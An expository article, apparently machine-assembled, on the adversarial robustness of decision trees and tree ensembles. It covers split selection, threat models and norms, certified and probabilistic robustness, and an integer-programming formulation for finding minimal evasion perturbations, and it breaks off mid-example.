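# Adversarial robustness of decision trees, tree ensembles and kernel density trees

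## Decision trees, ensembles and perturbed inputs

A decision tree predicts a label or a number by putting an input through a sequence of tests. Each test compares one feature of the input with a fixed threshold, and the result determines which test comes next, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's predictions withstand small changes to the input that are chosen to cause an error. A tree's weak points are easy to locate because they lie near the thresholds, where a tiny change can send an input to a leaf with a different prediction.

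*Partition Trees* (2026) traces decision trees to Morgan and Sonquist's Automatic Interaction Detection (1963) and Kass's CHAID (1980), which fitted constant predictions on regions chosen from the data. Breiman and colleagues' 1984 book set out CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which systematized the construction of trees for both tasks. The Python library scikit-learn uses an optimized version of CART, and the training formulas below follow its user guide, *Decision Trees*.

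One very small tree will serve as the example throughout. It has two features, x1 and x2, and two labels, A and B:

- if x1 is above 0.5, predict B;
- if x1 is at most 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.3, predict A;
- if x1 is at most 0.5 and x2 is above 0.3, predict B.

The input (0.45, 0.2) gets the label A. Add slightly more than 0.05 to x1 and it gets the label B.

### How training picks the splits

Suppose the training data consist of eight points. Three have the label A: (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.15) and (0.4, 0.2). The other five have the label B: (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, 0.05), (0.7, 0.18), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.8).

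CART first lists candidate splits by sorting each feature's training values and placing a threshold halfway between each neighbouring pair (Good, 2024, *Trustworthy Learning using Uncertain Interpretation of Data*). Eight distinct values give seven thresholds per feature, so the two features here give 14 candidates. Any other threshold would divide the training data in the same way as one of these.

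To rank the candidates, training needs a measure of how mixed the labels are on each side. The usual one is Gini impurity. If p_k is the share of points with label k, then

G = Σ p_k (1 − p_k) = 1 − Σ p_k²

This is the chance that two points drawn at random, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all the labels agree and 0.5 for an even mix of two labels. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of points on each:

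(n_left / n) · G_left + (n_right / n) · G_right

and the lowest score wins. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, is a common alternative to Gini and slots into the same formula.

Before any split, the eight points have impurity 1 − (3/8)² − (5/8)² ≈ 0.469. Splitting at x1 = 0.5 leaves three A's and one B on the left (impurity 0.375) and four B's on the right (impurity 0), for a score of about 0.188. The next-best split, at x1 = 0.25, scores 0.208, and the best split on x2, at 0.3, scores 0.300. The root therefore tests x1 against 0.5. The procedure then repeats on each side, using only that side's points. The right side is pure and becomes a leaf. On the left, splitting at x2 = 0.3 separates the B from the three A's. Both children are pure, which completes the tree.

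This method is greedy because it takes the best split at each node and never revises an earlier one. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm keeps the worst-case running time manageable as the problem grows, so practical software uses greedy search. It usually also stops early or prunes, because a tree grown until every leaf is pure tends to fit chance patterns in the training sample. scikit-learn offers limits on depth and on the number of points per leaf, and cost-complexity pruning, which picks the subtree that minimizes total impurity plus a penalty α for each leaf.

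The Gini score depends only on the labels on each side of a split, not on how far the points are from the threshold. If the B point at (0.6, 0.05) moves to (0.42, 0.05), the first split still scores 0.188, but its threshold becomes 0.41. The A point at x1 = 0.4 is then 0.01 from the threshold instead of 0.1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, point out that most tree-learning algorithms ignore these distances, so standard training does not favor splits that leave room around the data.

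### Leaf boxes and sudden changes of answer

Each leaf of a tree owns a box-shaped region of input space. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, build these boxes from the top down. The root's box is the whole space. Every split passes the parent's box to both children and shortens one interval: the left child keeps the part at or below the threshold, the right child the part above it. A leaf box is what remains when the splits run out. The example tree has three:

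- x1 in (−∞, 0.5] and x2 in (−∞, 0.3], with prediction A;
- x1 in (−∞, 0.5] and x2 in (0.3, ∞), with prediction B;
- x1 in (0.5, ∞) and any x2, with prediction B.

The boxes do not overlap and together they cover everything, including places where no training point ever fell.

Within a box the output is constant, and that goes for the confidence score as well as the label. A classification tree normally reports, as the probability of a class, the fraction of training points in the leaf that belong to it. In the example every leaf is pure, so (0.1, 0.1) gets A with probability 1, and so does (0.4999, 0.2), and then at (0.5001, 0.2) the probability of A is 0. A user who looks only at the score gets no warning near the edge. Good notes that fully grown trees always predict with full confidence, unless the training set contains points with identical features and different labels. Pruning can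 bring the score below 1, but it is still one number for the whole box. (Soft trees, which send an input partly down both branches, replace the jump with a slope.)

A decision tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it does not exist. The standard attacks on neural networks use the gradient to find which way to push an input, so they cannot find a direction on a tree. Chen and colleagues remark that this might lead people to believe that trees are more robust than neural networks, but their own experiments are evidence against that. The missing gradient makes small harmful changes harder to find by one popular method, but the threshold is still 0.05 away from the input.

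### Random forests and boosting

People rarely use a single decision tree when accuracy is the main concern. A small change in the training data can alter an early split and everything below it, so trees trained on different samples vary a lot. Tree ensembles reduce this variation by combining many trees.

In a random forest the trees are independent of each other. Each one trains on its own random resample of the data and considers only a random subset of features at each node. The forest then takes a majority vote, or averages the trees' class probabilities. Gradient boosting builds its trees in order instead. The model is a sum,

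F(x) = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_K(x)

and each new tree is fitted to reduce the error that the earlier trees have left, while those earlier trees stay fixed. Its leaves hold real-valued scores. For two classes, the sign of the total gives the label. A forest's vote fits the same format if each tree contributes +1 or −1, which is why Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, could treat both kinds of model as one.

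Like a single tree, an ensemble is constant on boxes. Each box is the overlap of one leaf box from each tree, and in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of trees. The ensemble's confidence changes in many steps, where a single tree's changes in one abrupt jump, but one step can still move the total across zero.

Both kinds of ensemble are important for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, with a meaning for each column. Good called tree-based methods state of the art on such data in October 2024. Chen and colleagues note that 17 of the 29 winning solutions on the blog of the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used XGBoost, a boosting package. The gain over a single tree can be large. In Good's cross-validation on 12 public data sets, an ordinary random forest beat an ordinary tree on 11 and tied on the twelfth. On a letter-recognition set, the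 tree scored 88.1%, the forest 96.8% and XGBoost 96.5%, but all three scored 94.0% on the small iris set. These models are also used where people have a motive to fool them, such as in fraud and malware detection.

### What may change, and by how much

"Small changes in the data" can refer to the training data or to the inputs a trained tree receives. Changes to the training data, through noise, wrong labels or deliberate tampering, produce a different tree, while changes to an input at prediction time leave the tree and its thresholds fixed. Adversarial robustness here means robustness to the second kind of change, which the security literature calls evasion. An example is whether the tree's prediction changes when the input (0.45, 0.2) becomes (0.51, 0.2).

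An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input features, within a stated limit, chosen to make the prediction wrong. Even without a real adversary, the worst case is a fallback when nobody knows what disturbances the inputs will meet in use. In both settings, one successful change is enough to show that the prediction is not robust. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, in *Treant*, contrast this with models of random noise, because an attacker who has found a change that works will use it with probability 1, however rare it would be by chance.

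The threat model sets the limit by specifying which features may change, in which direction and how far. Calzavara and colleagues define theirs as a list of rules and a budget. Each rule names a feature, the range of values to which the rule applies, the amounts the attacker may add, and how much of the budget each use consumes. The attacker can apply rules in any order until the budget runs out. This covers cases that a plain distance does not. For example, a loan applicant might be able to raise one figure but not lower it, and have no influence on another.

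Whether an input is robust can depend on the threat model. If x1 can only decrease, the point (0.45, 0.2) can no longer cross the threshold x1 = 0.5, and an attacker can reach B only by raising x2 by more than 0.1. If x2 is also fixed, the prediction cannot change, however large the perturbation budget.

Most research uses a simpler threat model in which any feature may move in either direction, as long as the total change δ stays within a perturbation radius in some norm. Four norms are standard. When only one feature has to move, they all give the same value except L0, which counts the changed features and ignores how far they move. The norms differ more when two features have to move, as at the point (0.7, 0.5), which the example tree labels B. To reach A, x1 must fall to 0.5 and x2 to 0.3, so δ = (−0.2, −0.2).

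| Norm | What it measures | Size of (−0.2, −0.2) | Changes it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed features | 2 | few features, by any amount |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.4 | few features, by limited amounts |
| L2 | Euclidean length, √(Σ δ_i²) | about 0.283 | small changes, less concentrated |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.2 | many features, each by as little as possible |

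A radius of 0.25 therefore allows this change under L∞ but not under L1 or L2. Radii in different norms are not comparable. Neither are radii on differently scaled features, so Chen and colleagues first rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no features, L1 gives the same number as L0, and L∞ is useless because any change has size 1.

### Measuring robustness

For a single input, the natural quantity is the smallest adversarial perturbation. Given a model f and an input x that it classifies correctly,

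r*(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

For (0.45, 0.2), the B box on the right is 0.05 away and the upper B box is 0.1 away, so r* = 0.05 under L1, L2 and L∞ (and 1 under L0). A change of exactly 0.05 brings x1 to 0.5, which still counts as "at most 0.5", so a successful change has to exceed 0.05.

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An input that the model misclassifies before any perturbation counts as a failure. For a single tree, *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) requires that the prediction be correct and that no leaf the attacker can reach have a different label. An adversarial accuracy figure means little without the norm and the radius. If the eight training points above also served as the test set, ordinary accuracy would be 100%. Adversarial accuracy would be 100% under L∞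 changes of up to 0.05, 62.5% at 0.12, and 25% at 0.25, where only the two B points farthest from the A box would still be classified correctly under every allowed change.

With three leaves, one can read r* off the boxes. For large ensembles the exact value can be too expensive to compute, and then there are two ways to approach it. An attack searches for a perturbation that works. If it finds one, its size is an upper bound on r*, and the input is certainly not robust at that radius. Verification methods work from below, by proving that no perturbation under a certain size can succeed. A proven lower bound of this kind is a certificate. So for every input

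certificate ≤ r* ≤ size of any successful attack

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, since a better search might have succeeded. Even a successful attack can find perturbations much larger than the smallest that would work. Chen and colleagues trained a boosted model of 1,000 trees in the standard way to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, and it reached 99.8% accuracy. On 100 test images, a general-purpose attack that needs only the model's outputs found adversarial perturbations with an average L∞ size of 0.168, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. An exact but much slower method put the true average minimum at 0.064. For an image with those two values, someone who ran the first attack with a limit of 0.1 would find nothing and might well report the image as safe. The same problem occurs with single trees. On a diabetes data set, a greedy attack designed for them found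 perturbations averaging 0.206, compared with a true average minimum of 0.060.

A certificate can understate the true robust radius r*, but it can't overstate it. This affects two summary measures. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a certificate at least that large. The average certified radius is the mean certificate over the test set, with wrong predictions counted as zero. Both can understate a model's robustness, because a low value may reflect a loose proof rather than a fragile model. Good gives an extreme example, an ensemble of 2n + 1 classifiers in which n always predict class 0 and n + 1 always predict class 1. No perturbation can change the majority, so r* is infinite. But the averaged score for class 1 is 0.667 with three classifiers and 0.505 with 101, so a certificate based on how far that score exceeds one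 half shrinks towards zero as the ensemble grows.

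## Worst-case perturbation when the noise distribution is unknown

Most tree models in use face no attacker, but Good argues in the thesis chapter on robustness that adversarial perturbation is a useful framework for analyzing a model when the distribution of natural perturbations is unknown. Features pick up errors from sensors, rounding, and the randomness of the process they record. Engineers sometimes know the distribution of these errors, for example from a sensor's specification, but often even the sources are unknown. Calculating a model's average accuracy under noise requires that distribution, while a worst-case test requires only a limit on the size of the noise.

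High adversarial accuracy guarantees a minimum accuracy under a large family of noise distributions, but low adversarial accuracy is very weak evidence about accuracy under noise.

### A floor under accuracy

Write A(r) for the adversarial accuracy at radius r, and suppose that the noise never exceeds r in the chosen norm and never changes the correct label. Every input that counts towards A(r) keeps its correct prediction under all changes of that size, including whichever one the noise happens to make. Therefore

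accuracy under noise ≥ A(r)

This holds even if the noise is lopsided, correlated across features or dependent on the input.

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it needs a second inequality. Let q be the probability that the noise stays within r, and suppose that the noise is independent of the input. Each input that counts towards A(r) is safe with probability at least q, so

accuracy under noise ≥ q · A(r)

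With A(r) = 90% and q = 95%, the floor is 85.5%. If the noise can depend on the input, the large errors might fall mostly on inputs that would otherwise have been safe, and the floor drops to A(r) + q − 1, or 85%. The gap grows when the figures are lower: if both are 60%, the two floors are 36% and 20%. (The product still holds if only the direction of the noise depends on the input, as long as every input has at least a probability q of noise no larger than r.)

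Since the inequality holds at every radius, one can use the radius that gives the highest lower bound on accuracy. Suppose independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.04 is added to both features of the example tree's eight training points. Just under an L∞ radius of 0.1, adversarial accuracy is still 100% and the noise stays within the radius 97.5% of the time, so the lower bound is 97.5%. The true accuracy under this noise is about 99.7%. At a radius of 0.12, the lower bound is only 62% because three of the points are no longer robust.

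These three points show why ordinary noise rarely lowers accuracy to A(r), which is 62.5% at this radius. The A point (0.4, 0.2) fails if either feature rises by more than 0.1. The B point (0.3, 0.4) fails if x2 falls by 0.1, and the B point (0.6, 0.05) fails if x1 falls by 0.1. Lowering both features by 0.12 breaks the two B points but moves the A point further inside its box. No single shift within the radius breaks all three. When noise is independent of the input, accuracy is an average over single shifts, so here it cannot fall below 75%. To reach 62.5%, the noise has to depend on the input and shift each of the three points in a direction that makes it fail.

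Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction survives noise from a known distribution. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a prediction as surviving if it is correct, and measure the lowest probability of survival under any distribution in an allowed set. They prove that, averaged over the data, this measure lies between adversarial accuracy and the probabilistic robustness under any one distribution in the set. They also prove that it equals adversarial accuracy if the set is unrestricted, because a distribution can then put all its weight on one perturbation, chosen separately for each input. Noise that is independent of the input can give a value this low only if one shift happens to break every fragile input.

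Some natural noise depends on the input. Wang and colleagues mention camera noise that increases in dark regions and motion blur that depends on an object's speed. But there is no particular reason to expect either to push inputs towards the nearest threshold, so the worst case is still pessimistic for them too.

### Inputs that fail the worst-case test

If a tree has a single threshold at 0.5, an input at 0.48 fails the worst-case test at any radius above 0.02, whatever the noise distribution. The probability that noise pushes the input across the threshold is 30% for uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05, and 2.3% for Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01.

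The disagreement is much larger with several features. Suppose ten features have the value 0.48, each with a threshold at 0.5 and independent noise. One tree changes its prediction only if all ten features cross their thresholds, and another changes its prediction if any one does.

| What flips the prediction | Smallest L∞ change | Flip probability, uniform noise of radius 0.05 | Flip probability, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 |
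|---|---|---|---|
| One feature crosses | 0.02 | 30% | 2.3% |
| All ten features cross | 0.02 | 0.0006% | below 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Any of ten features crosses | 0.02 | 97% | 21% |

Three models with the same smallest adversarial perturbation in the L∞ norm have flip probabilities ranging from about six in a million to 97% under the same uniform noise. Ranking them by the size of that perturbation would treat them as equally robust.

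Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary in benign environments, where it is enough to keep the risk of an error below an acceptable threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the related objection that worst-case training is overly conservative, and proposes a method that tolerates errors on a small proportion of perturbations. Both works are about neural networks, but the table shows that the objection also applies to trees.

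The objection is good if the noise distribution is known. The tiny probabilities in the middle row depend on the ten errors being independent. If all ten readings share the same error because they come from one badly calibrated instrument, they cross together, and under uniform noise the probability rises from 0.0006% back to 30%. The worst-case test makes no assumption about correlation, so it cannot go wrong in this way. Wang and colleagues point out that the distribution is rarely known in practice, and that the Gaussian and uniform noise common in research papers is only illustrative.

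As a compromise, their own method searches a family of Gaussian mixtures for the noise that does the most damage within the radius. On neural networks that classify images, this gave lower robustness estimates than the usual fixed distributions. The search relies on a differentiable loss, so a tree with hard thresholds would need a different search procedure.

### Norm and scale

A worst-case test requires both a maximum size for the noise and a definition of "size". Choosing that definition requires much of the knowledge about the noise that the test appears not to need.

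Suppose each of the 784 features in a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise on a single feature stays within ±4σ with probability 0.99994, and the noise on all 784 does so about 95% of the time. An L∞ test at radius 4σ therefore gives a lower bound of about 0.95 · A(4σ). The L2 length of the same noise is close to √784 · σ = 28σ and varies by less than 1σ from draw to draw, so an L2 test needs a radius of about 29σ to contain the noise with the same probability.

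Neither region resembles the noise very closely. The L2 ball includes a change of 29σ to a single pixel, which the noise would practically never produce but which could easily move that pixel across a tree's threshold. The L∞ box includes corners where every pixel moves by 4σ, which gives the perturbation an L2 length of 112σ. A model can therefore fail either test because of a perturbation that the noise would never produce. The problem is smaller for a tree that uses few features, since noise in the others has no effect. If a tree splits on ten of the 784 pixels, the noise in those ten typically has an L2 length of around 3σ.

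Scaling matters at least as much. Suppose that, for the input (0.45, 0.2) in the example tree, the noise has standard deviation 0.01 in x1 and 0.1 in x2. The smallest adversarial perturbation is 0.05 through x1, which is five standard deviations, and noise exceeds it about three times in ten million. The other threshold is 0.1 away, which is one standard deviation of x2, and noise crosses it 16% of the time. The worst-case test therefore picks the threshold that noise is less likely to cross. Dividing each feature by the standard deviation of its noise corrects this, because the distances become 5 and 1, but it requires knowing quite a lot about the noise.

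Rescaling each feature to the 0-to-1 range requires no such knowledge. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) does this, so its radius is a fraction of each feature's range. Using one radius for every feature then amounts to assuming that errors are proportional to the range. A single extreme value can double a feature's range, which halves the scaled size of the same sensor error. The paper's threat model allows a separate limit for each feature and direction, which could describe unequal errors, but its experiments always use one L∞ radius for all features.

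### Choosing a radius

If a thermometer is accurate to within half a degree, the radius for the temperature feature is half a degree. Researchers who compare methods on public data sets usually have no such information. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, write that, as far as they know, earlier researchers chose the radius arbitrarily for each data set, and they propose an algorithm for choosing it.

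Their algorithm looks for the radius at which an ordinary random forest loses a set proportion of its accuracy. The loss is

η(r) = 1 − A(r) / (ordinary accuracy)

and the target is 10%, so a forest with 80% accuracy should have an adversarial accuracy of 72% at the chosen radius. The procedure is:

1. Train the forest in the standard way and guess a radius.
2. For each test input, use a solver to check whether some perturbation within the radius flips the prediction.
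3. Calculate η and use Newton's method to choose the next radius. After a certain number of steps, switch to interpolating between the two best guesses on either side of the target.
4. Repeat until η is close enough to 10% or the radius has almost stopped changing.

For every input, the algorithm stores the smallest successful perturbation found so far, which saves many of the later checks.

The resulting L∞ radii are 0.06 for a German credit data set, 0.05 for wine, 0.04 for ionosphere (a set of radar measurements), 0.007 for malware prediction, 0.0033 for the Adult census data and 0.000152 for a fraud-detection set. The largest is about 400 times the smallest, so a single radius for all of them would make some tests far too easy and others far too hard. On the larger or more complex data sets, forests with deeper trees tended to give smaller radii. The number of trees mattered little once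 there were enough of them. Gerlach and colleagues therefore suggest running the search on a forest with a tenth as many trees and a similar depth. This made the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster, though they say the strategy still needs testing.

The 10% target does not transfer reliably, even to another random forest. Among forests later tuned for both accuracy and adversarial accuracy, the median forest's accuracy fell from 77% to 10% on the fraud data at the chosen radius, but only from 85% to 84% on Adult. A more basic limitation for natural noise is that the radius comes from the forest's own weakness, and the target is low because detectors would probably flag larger attacks. Neither depends on how inaccurate the inputs will be.

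Vos and Verwer use the data to find out when a radius is too large. The radius defines a box of allowed perturbations around each data point. If two points with different labels have overlapping boxes, an attacker can move both to the same place, where a classifier can assign only one label. Any classifier will therefore misclassify at least one of the two under attack.

A point may overlap with several others, so counting all the overlaps would count some errors more than once. Instead, draw a graph with the points of one class on the left and those of the other on the right, and connect each overlapping pair. A matching is a set of connections in which no point appears twice. Each of its pairs forces a separate error, so if the largest matching has M pairs among n points,

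A(r) ≤ 1 − M / n

for every possible classifier. By König's theorem, M is also the smallest number of points whose removal eliminates every overlap. A sufficiently flexible classifier could get all the remaining points right under every allowed perturbation, so no tighter bound is possible for that sample.

For the eight training points at L∞ radius 0.12, the only overlaps are between the A point (0.4, 0.2) and the B points (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.05). Both involve the same A point, so M = 1 and the bound is 87.5%. The example tree scores only 62.5%, but moving its thresholds from 0.5 to 0.45 and from 0.3 to 0.275 raises its score to the bound, and the tree still classifies all eight unperturbed points correctly. At radius 0.25, each of the three A points can be paired with a different B point, so the bound drops to 62.5%. A model that always predicts B already achieves this, so comparing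 learning algorithms at that radius would be pointless.

Vos and Verwer also find on real data that the effect of a given radius depends on the data set. A radius of 0.1 has no effect on the bound for the cylinder-bands data set, but on a blood-transfusion data set, no model can beat always predicting the majority class at that radius. They therefore choose three radii per data set for their experiments, where the bound is at 25%, 50% and 75% of its range.

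The theorem covers two-class problems and applies to a particular sample. A small sample may contain few close pairs even if the population contains many, so a high bound on 100 points is weak evidence that a robust classifier exists. A radius that makes a comparison informative may also be unrelated to the noise in a given application. A curve of A(r) over many radii is more useful than a single value, because someone who later learns about the noise can combine the curve with q to get a floor.

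### Calculating robustness to known noise

When the noise distribution is known, trees allow a more direct calculation because their decision boundaries are explicit. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (Schweimer and Scher, 2022) calculates the probability that a disturbed input keeps the label the model gave to the original. This measures only consistency, so a wrong prediction that never changes has a robustness of 1.

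They collect all the thresholds for each feature and cut the input space at every one of them, which produces a grid of boxes. If feature i has t_i distinct thresholds, the number of boxes is

(t_1 + 1) · (t_2 + 1) · … · (t_N + 1)

The method runs the model at the centre of each box to get its label, integrates the noise density over every box that has the same label as the original input, and adds up the results. The example tree has three leaves but gives four boxes, because it has one threshold per feature. The input (0.45, 0.2) lies in the only box labelled A. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 in both features, the perturbed input stays below the x1 threshold with probability 0.841 and below the x2 threshold with probability 0.977, so the robustness is their product, about 82%.

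For a random forest or a boosted model, the grid uses the thresholds of all the trees. Averaging the robustness of the individual trees doesn't work, because it matters whether they fail on the same noise. Suppose three voting trees agree on the original input, and each changes its prediction 10% of the time under noise. The forest's prediction also changes 10% of the time if the trees always change together, but it never changes if no two trees do.

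The main obstacle is the number of boxes. Two thresholds on each of 25 features produce 3²⁵ boxes, or about 850 billion. Good proves that averaging an ensemble's predicted label over noise is NP-hard, so a better grid is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. For Gaussian noise, Schweimer and Scher reduce the work by taking an ellipsoid that contains 99% of the probability and skipping every box outside its bounding box, which introduces an error of at most one percentage point.

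In practice it was much smaller. They trained a tree of depth at most 4 on the Iris flower data and gave 15 test flowers Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 in each feature. Robustness ranged from 0.567 to 0.9999, and the shortcut changed the results only in the fifth decimal place. They then shrank digit images to 5 × 5 pixels and trained a forest of five trees with a maximum depth of 3. For ten test images, the full calculation took 153 to 927 seconds per image, and the shortcut took 1 to 99 seconds. These times are long for such a small forest, and the paper reports that larger forests quickly exhaust the available storage.

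An alternative is to estimate the probability that the prediction flips by adding random noise many times and counting how often it changes. Schweimer and Scher compared their method with a million random draws per input, on single trees with 9 to 100 features, and the results differed only from the third decimal place onward. They expect sampling to do worse with more features, but that seems doubtful for a plain estimate of the flip probability, because the standard error with a million draws is at most 0.0005 regardless of the number of features. Sampling is less suited to rare flips. If the flip probability is six in a million, a million draws would produce about six flips, too few for a precise estimate.

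The exact method also needs a tractable distribution. It handles Gaussian noise, independent features with simple distributions, and correlated noise that can be transformed into a Gaussian. In one experiment with a boosted model of six trees, Schweimer and Scher gave the four Iris features normal, exponential, chi-squared and lognormal noise with correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Several flowers had a robustness of exactly 1, because some of these distributions have a lower limit and the flowers' measurements were already above every threshold the noise might otherwise have pushed them across. Standard numerical integration often gave them unstable results for more complicated noise.

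### Resilience to a different test sample

All the floors above use A(r) for the population of future inputs, but a test set only gives an estimate of it. In *Beyond Robustness* (2022), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues argue that this estimate depends too much on exactly where the test points fall. They illustrate this with a small tree and two test sets of ten points each, in nearly the same positions. Ordinary accuracy is 90% on both sets, but adversarial accuracy is 70% on one and 40% on the other, because more of the second set's points lie close to a threshold.

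The proposed alternative is resilience. A classifier is resilient on a test input if that input counts towards adversarial accuracy and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction for any other point in a small neighbourhood around it. The neighbourhood represents inputs that could have been sampled instead. In the illustration, resilience is 40% on both test sets.

The first step in calculating resilience is to analyze the model without test data and find regions where no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. A robust test input is then resilient if its whole neighbourhood lies inside these regions. For ensembles, finding the exact regions can take too much computation, so the analysis uses only a part of them that it can prove safe and gives a lower bound on resilience. With trees of depth 3 on a diabetes data set, the analysis took seconds for nine trees and around 16 minutes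 for 17 trees.

Calzavara and colleagues tested how much the choice of test points matters by replacing every test point with a random neighbour and repeating this 100 times, on four data sets. The attacker could change one feature. For a standard seven-tree ensemble on breast-cancer data, with neighbours up to 0.07 away in each feature, adversarial accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 95.6% and ordinary accuracy from 94.1% to 95.6%. Across all the experiments, the largest ranges were about 7 percentage points for adversarial accuracy and 4 for ordinary accuracy.

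The most extreme case was a single tree of depth 5 on the sensorless data set, with perturbations of up to 0.20 and neighbours up to 0.03 away. Its accuracy was 100% and its adversarial accuracy 93.3%, but its resilience was only about 40%. A standard ensemble of seven trees on the same data had similar adversarial accuracy, at 98.5%, but much higher resilience, at least 91.2%.

Resilience is closely related to adversarial accuracy. If no allowed perturbation changes the prediction anywhere in the neighbourhood, the prediction must be the same throughout the neighbourhood and everywhere the attacker can reach from it. So when the perturbations and the neighbourhood use the same norm, with radii r and ε, resilience is adversarial accuracy at radius r + ε. In the sensorless experiment, it is adversarial accuracy against an attacker who can change one feature by up to 0.23 and all the others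 by up to 0.03. The drop from 93% to 40% means that many test points were just beyond the original attacker's reach. Plotting adversarial accuracy over several radii could also have shown this.

Resilience therefore requires choosing a second radius, and it does not remove ordinary sampling error. The diabetes test set has about 154 points, so an adversarial accuracy of 65% has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points from sampling alone. Small neighbourhoods also do not cover a change in the population, such as patients from a different hospital, which calls for trees trained to handle that kind of shift.

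## Finding the smallest change that flips a prediction

The smallest adversarial perturbation, r*, is easy to calculate exactly for a single tree. For an ensemble, calculating it exactly can take more than an hour per input, so researchers often bound it instead, with a certificate as the lower bound and a successful attack as the upper bound.

### One tree

To flip a tree's prediction, the input has to move into a leaf box with a different label. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the distance from the input to every such box and take the smallest. For each feature, the gap is zero if the input's value lies inside the box's interval, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer end. The largest gap is the L∞ distance to the box, and the sum of the gaps is the L1 distance. For the input (0.45, 0.2) in the example tree, this gives the r* of 0.05 found earlier.

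Writing out all the boxes takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Each split changes only one interval, so Chen and colleagues give a faster version that updates the distance on the way down the tree and takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

### Why ensembles are harder

Suppose three stumps vote by majority. The first predicts B when x1 exceeds 0.5, the second when x1 exceeds 0.6, and the third when x2 exceeds 0.4. Otherwise they predict A. All three predict A at (0.45, 0.2), so an attacker has to flip two of them. Raising x1 to just over 0.6 flips the first two stumps with an L∞ change of just over 0.15. Raising x1 past 0.5 and x2 past 0.4 flips the first and third, but needs an L∞ change of just over 0.2. The first change is smaller, so r* = 0.15.

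On their own, the stumps flip at distances of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.2. The second flip completes a majority, so r* is 0.15. Calculating each tree's distance separately works here, but it fails when two trees need incompatible changes. Suppose the second stump instead predicts B when x1 is below 0.3. Its own distance is still 0.15, but x1 can't be both above 0.5 and below 0.3, so the attacker also has to change x2, and r* rises to 0.2.

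An exact method has to keep track of which leaves can occur together. Three stumps have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of leaves, while 100 trees with 16 leaves each have 16¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. Many of these combinations are impossible because their leaves cover boxes of the input space that do not overlap.

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input gets a positive total score from an ensemble is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for finding the smallest change is unlikely to exist in general. That decision problem doesn't involve distance, so the result applies to any norm.

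Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into an ensemble. A 3-SAT problem has true-or-false variables and a list of m clauses, such as "u or not v or w", and the task is to find an assignment that makes every clause true. The ensemble has one feature per variable, where a value above 0.5 means true, and one tree per clause. Each tree tests the three variables in its clause. The only leaf reached when the clause is false has the value −m, and all the other leaves have the value 1.

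If an assignment satisfies every clause, the total score is m. If any clause is false, the total is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. An input with a positive score is therefore a solution to 3-SAT, so a fast way to find such inputs would solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

The trees in this construction have only three levels of splits, so keeping trees shallow does not remove the worst case. Ensembles trained on real data may be much easier than the worst case, so an exact solver is still worth trying.

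### The integer program

A mixed-integer linear program minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Solvers usually use branch and bound: they try different values for the whole-number variables and abandon a branch once a bound shows that it cannot beat the best solution so far. Kantchelian and colleagues write the attacker's problem in this form, using three kinds of variables:

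- a variable p for each distinct threshold, equal to 1 if the changed input is below the threshold and 0 if it is above;
- a variable l for each leaf, equal to 1 if the changed input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise;
- for the L∞ norm only, a variable b for the largest change to any feature.

The constraints exclude combinations of values that no input could produce, as well as inputs that keep the original label:

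- If a feature has thresholds in increasing order, then p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ … ≤ p_K, because a value below one threshold is also below all the higher ones.
- The leaf variables in each tree add up to 1.
- At the root of each tree, p equals the sum of the leaf variables on the "below" side. At every other split, p is at least the sum on the "below" side and at most 1 minus the sum on the "above" side.
- If the original score was negative, then Σ v_i l_i ≥ 0, where v_i is the score of leaf i.

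Only the p variables need to be declared as integers. Once their values are fixed, the constraints force each leaf variable to be 0 or 1, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

The model's output depends only on which interval between thresholds each feature lies in. The smallest change that moves a feature into a new interval stops just inside the nearer end, so each interval is a fixed distance from the feature's original value. The objective can therefore express these distances as a weighted sum of the p variables. For L2, the program minimizes the sum of squared distances, and the objective is still linear because the squares are constants calculated in advance.

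For the original three stumps and the input (0.45, 0.2), let p1, p2 and p3 stand for the thresholds at x1 = 0.5, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4. Each stump scores −1 for A and +1 for B. After substituting for the leaf variables, the L∞ program is to minimize b subject to:

- 0.15 − 0.05·p1 − 0.10·p2 ≤ b
- 0.20 − 0.20·p3 ≤ b
- p1 ≤ p2
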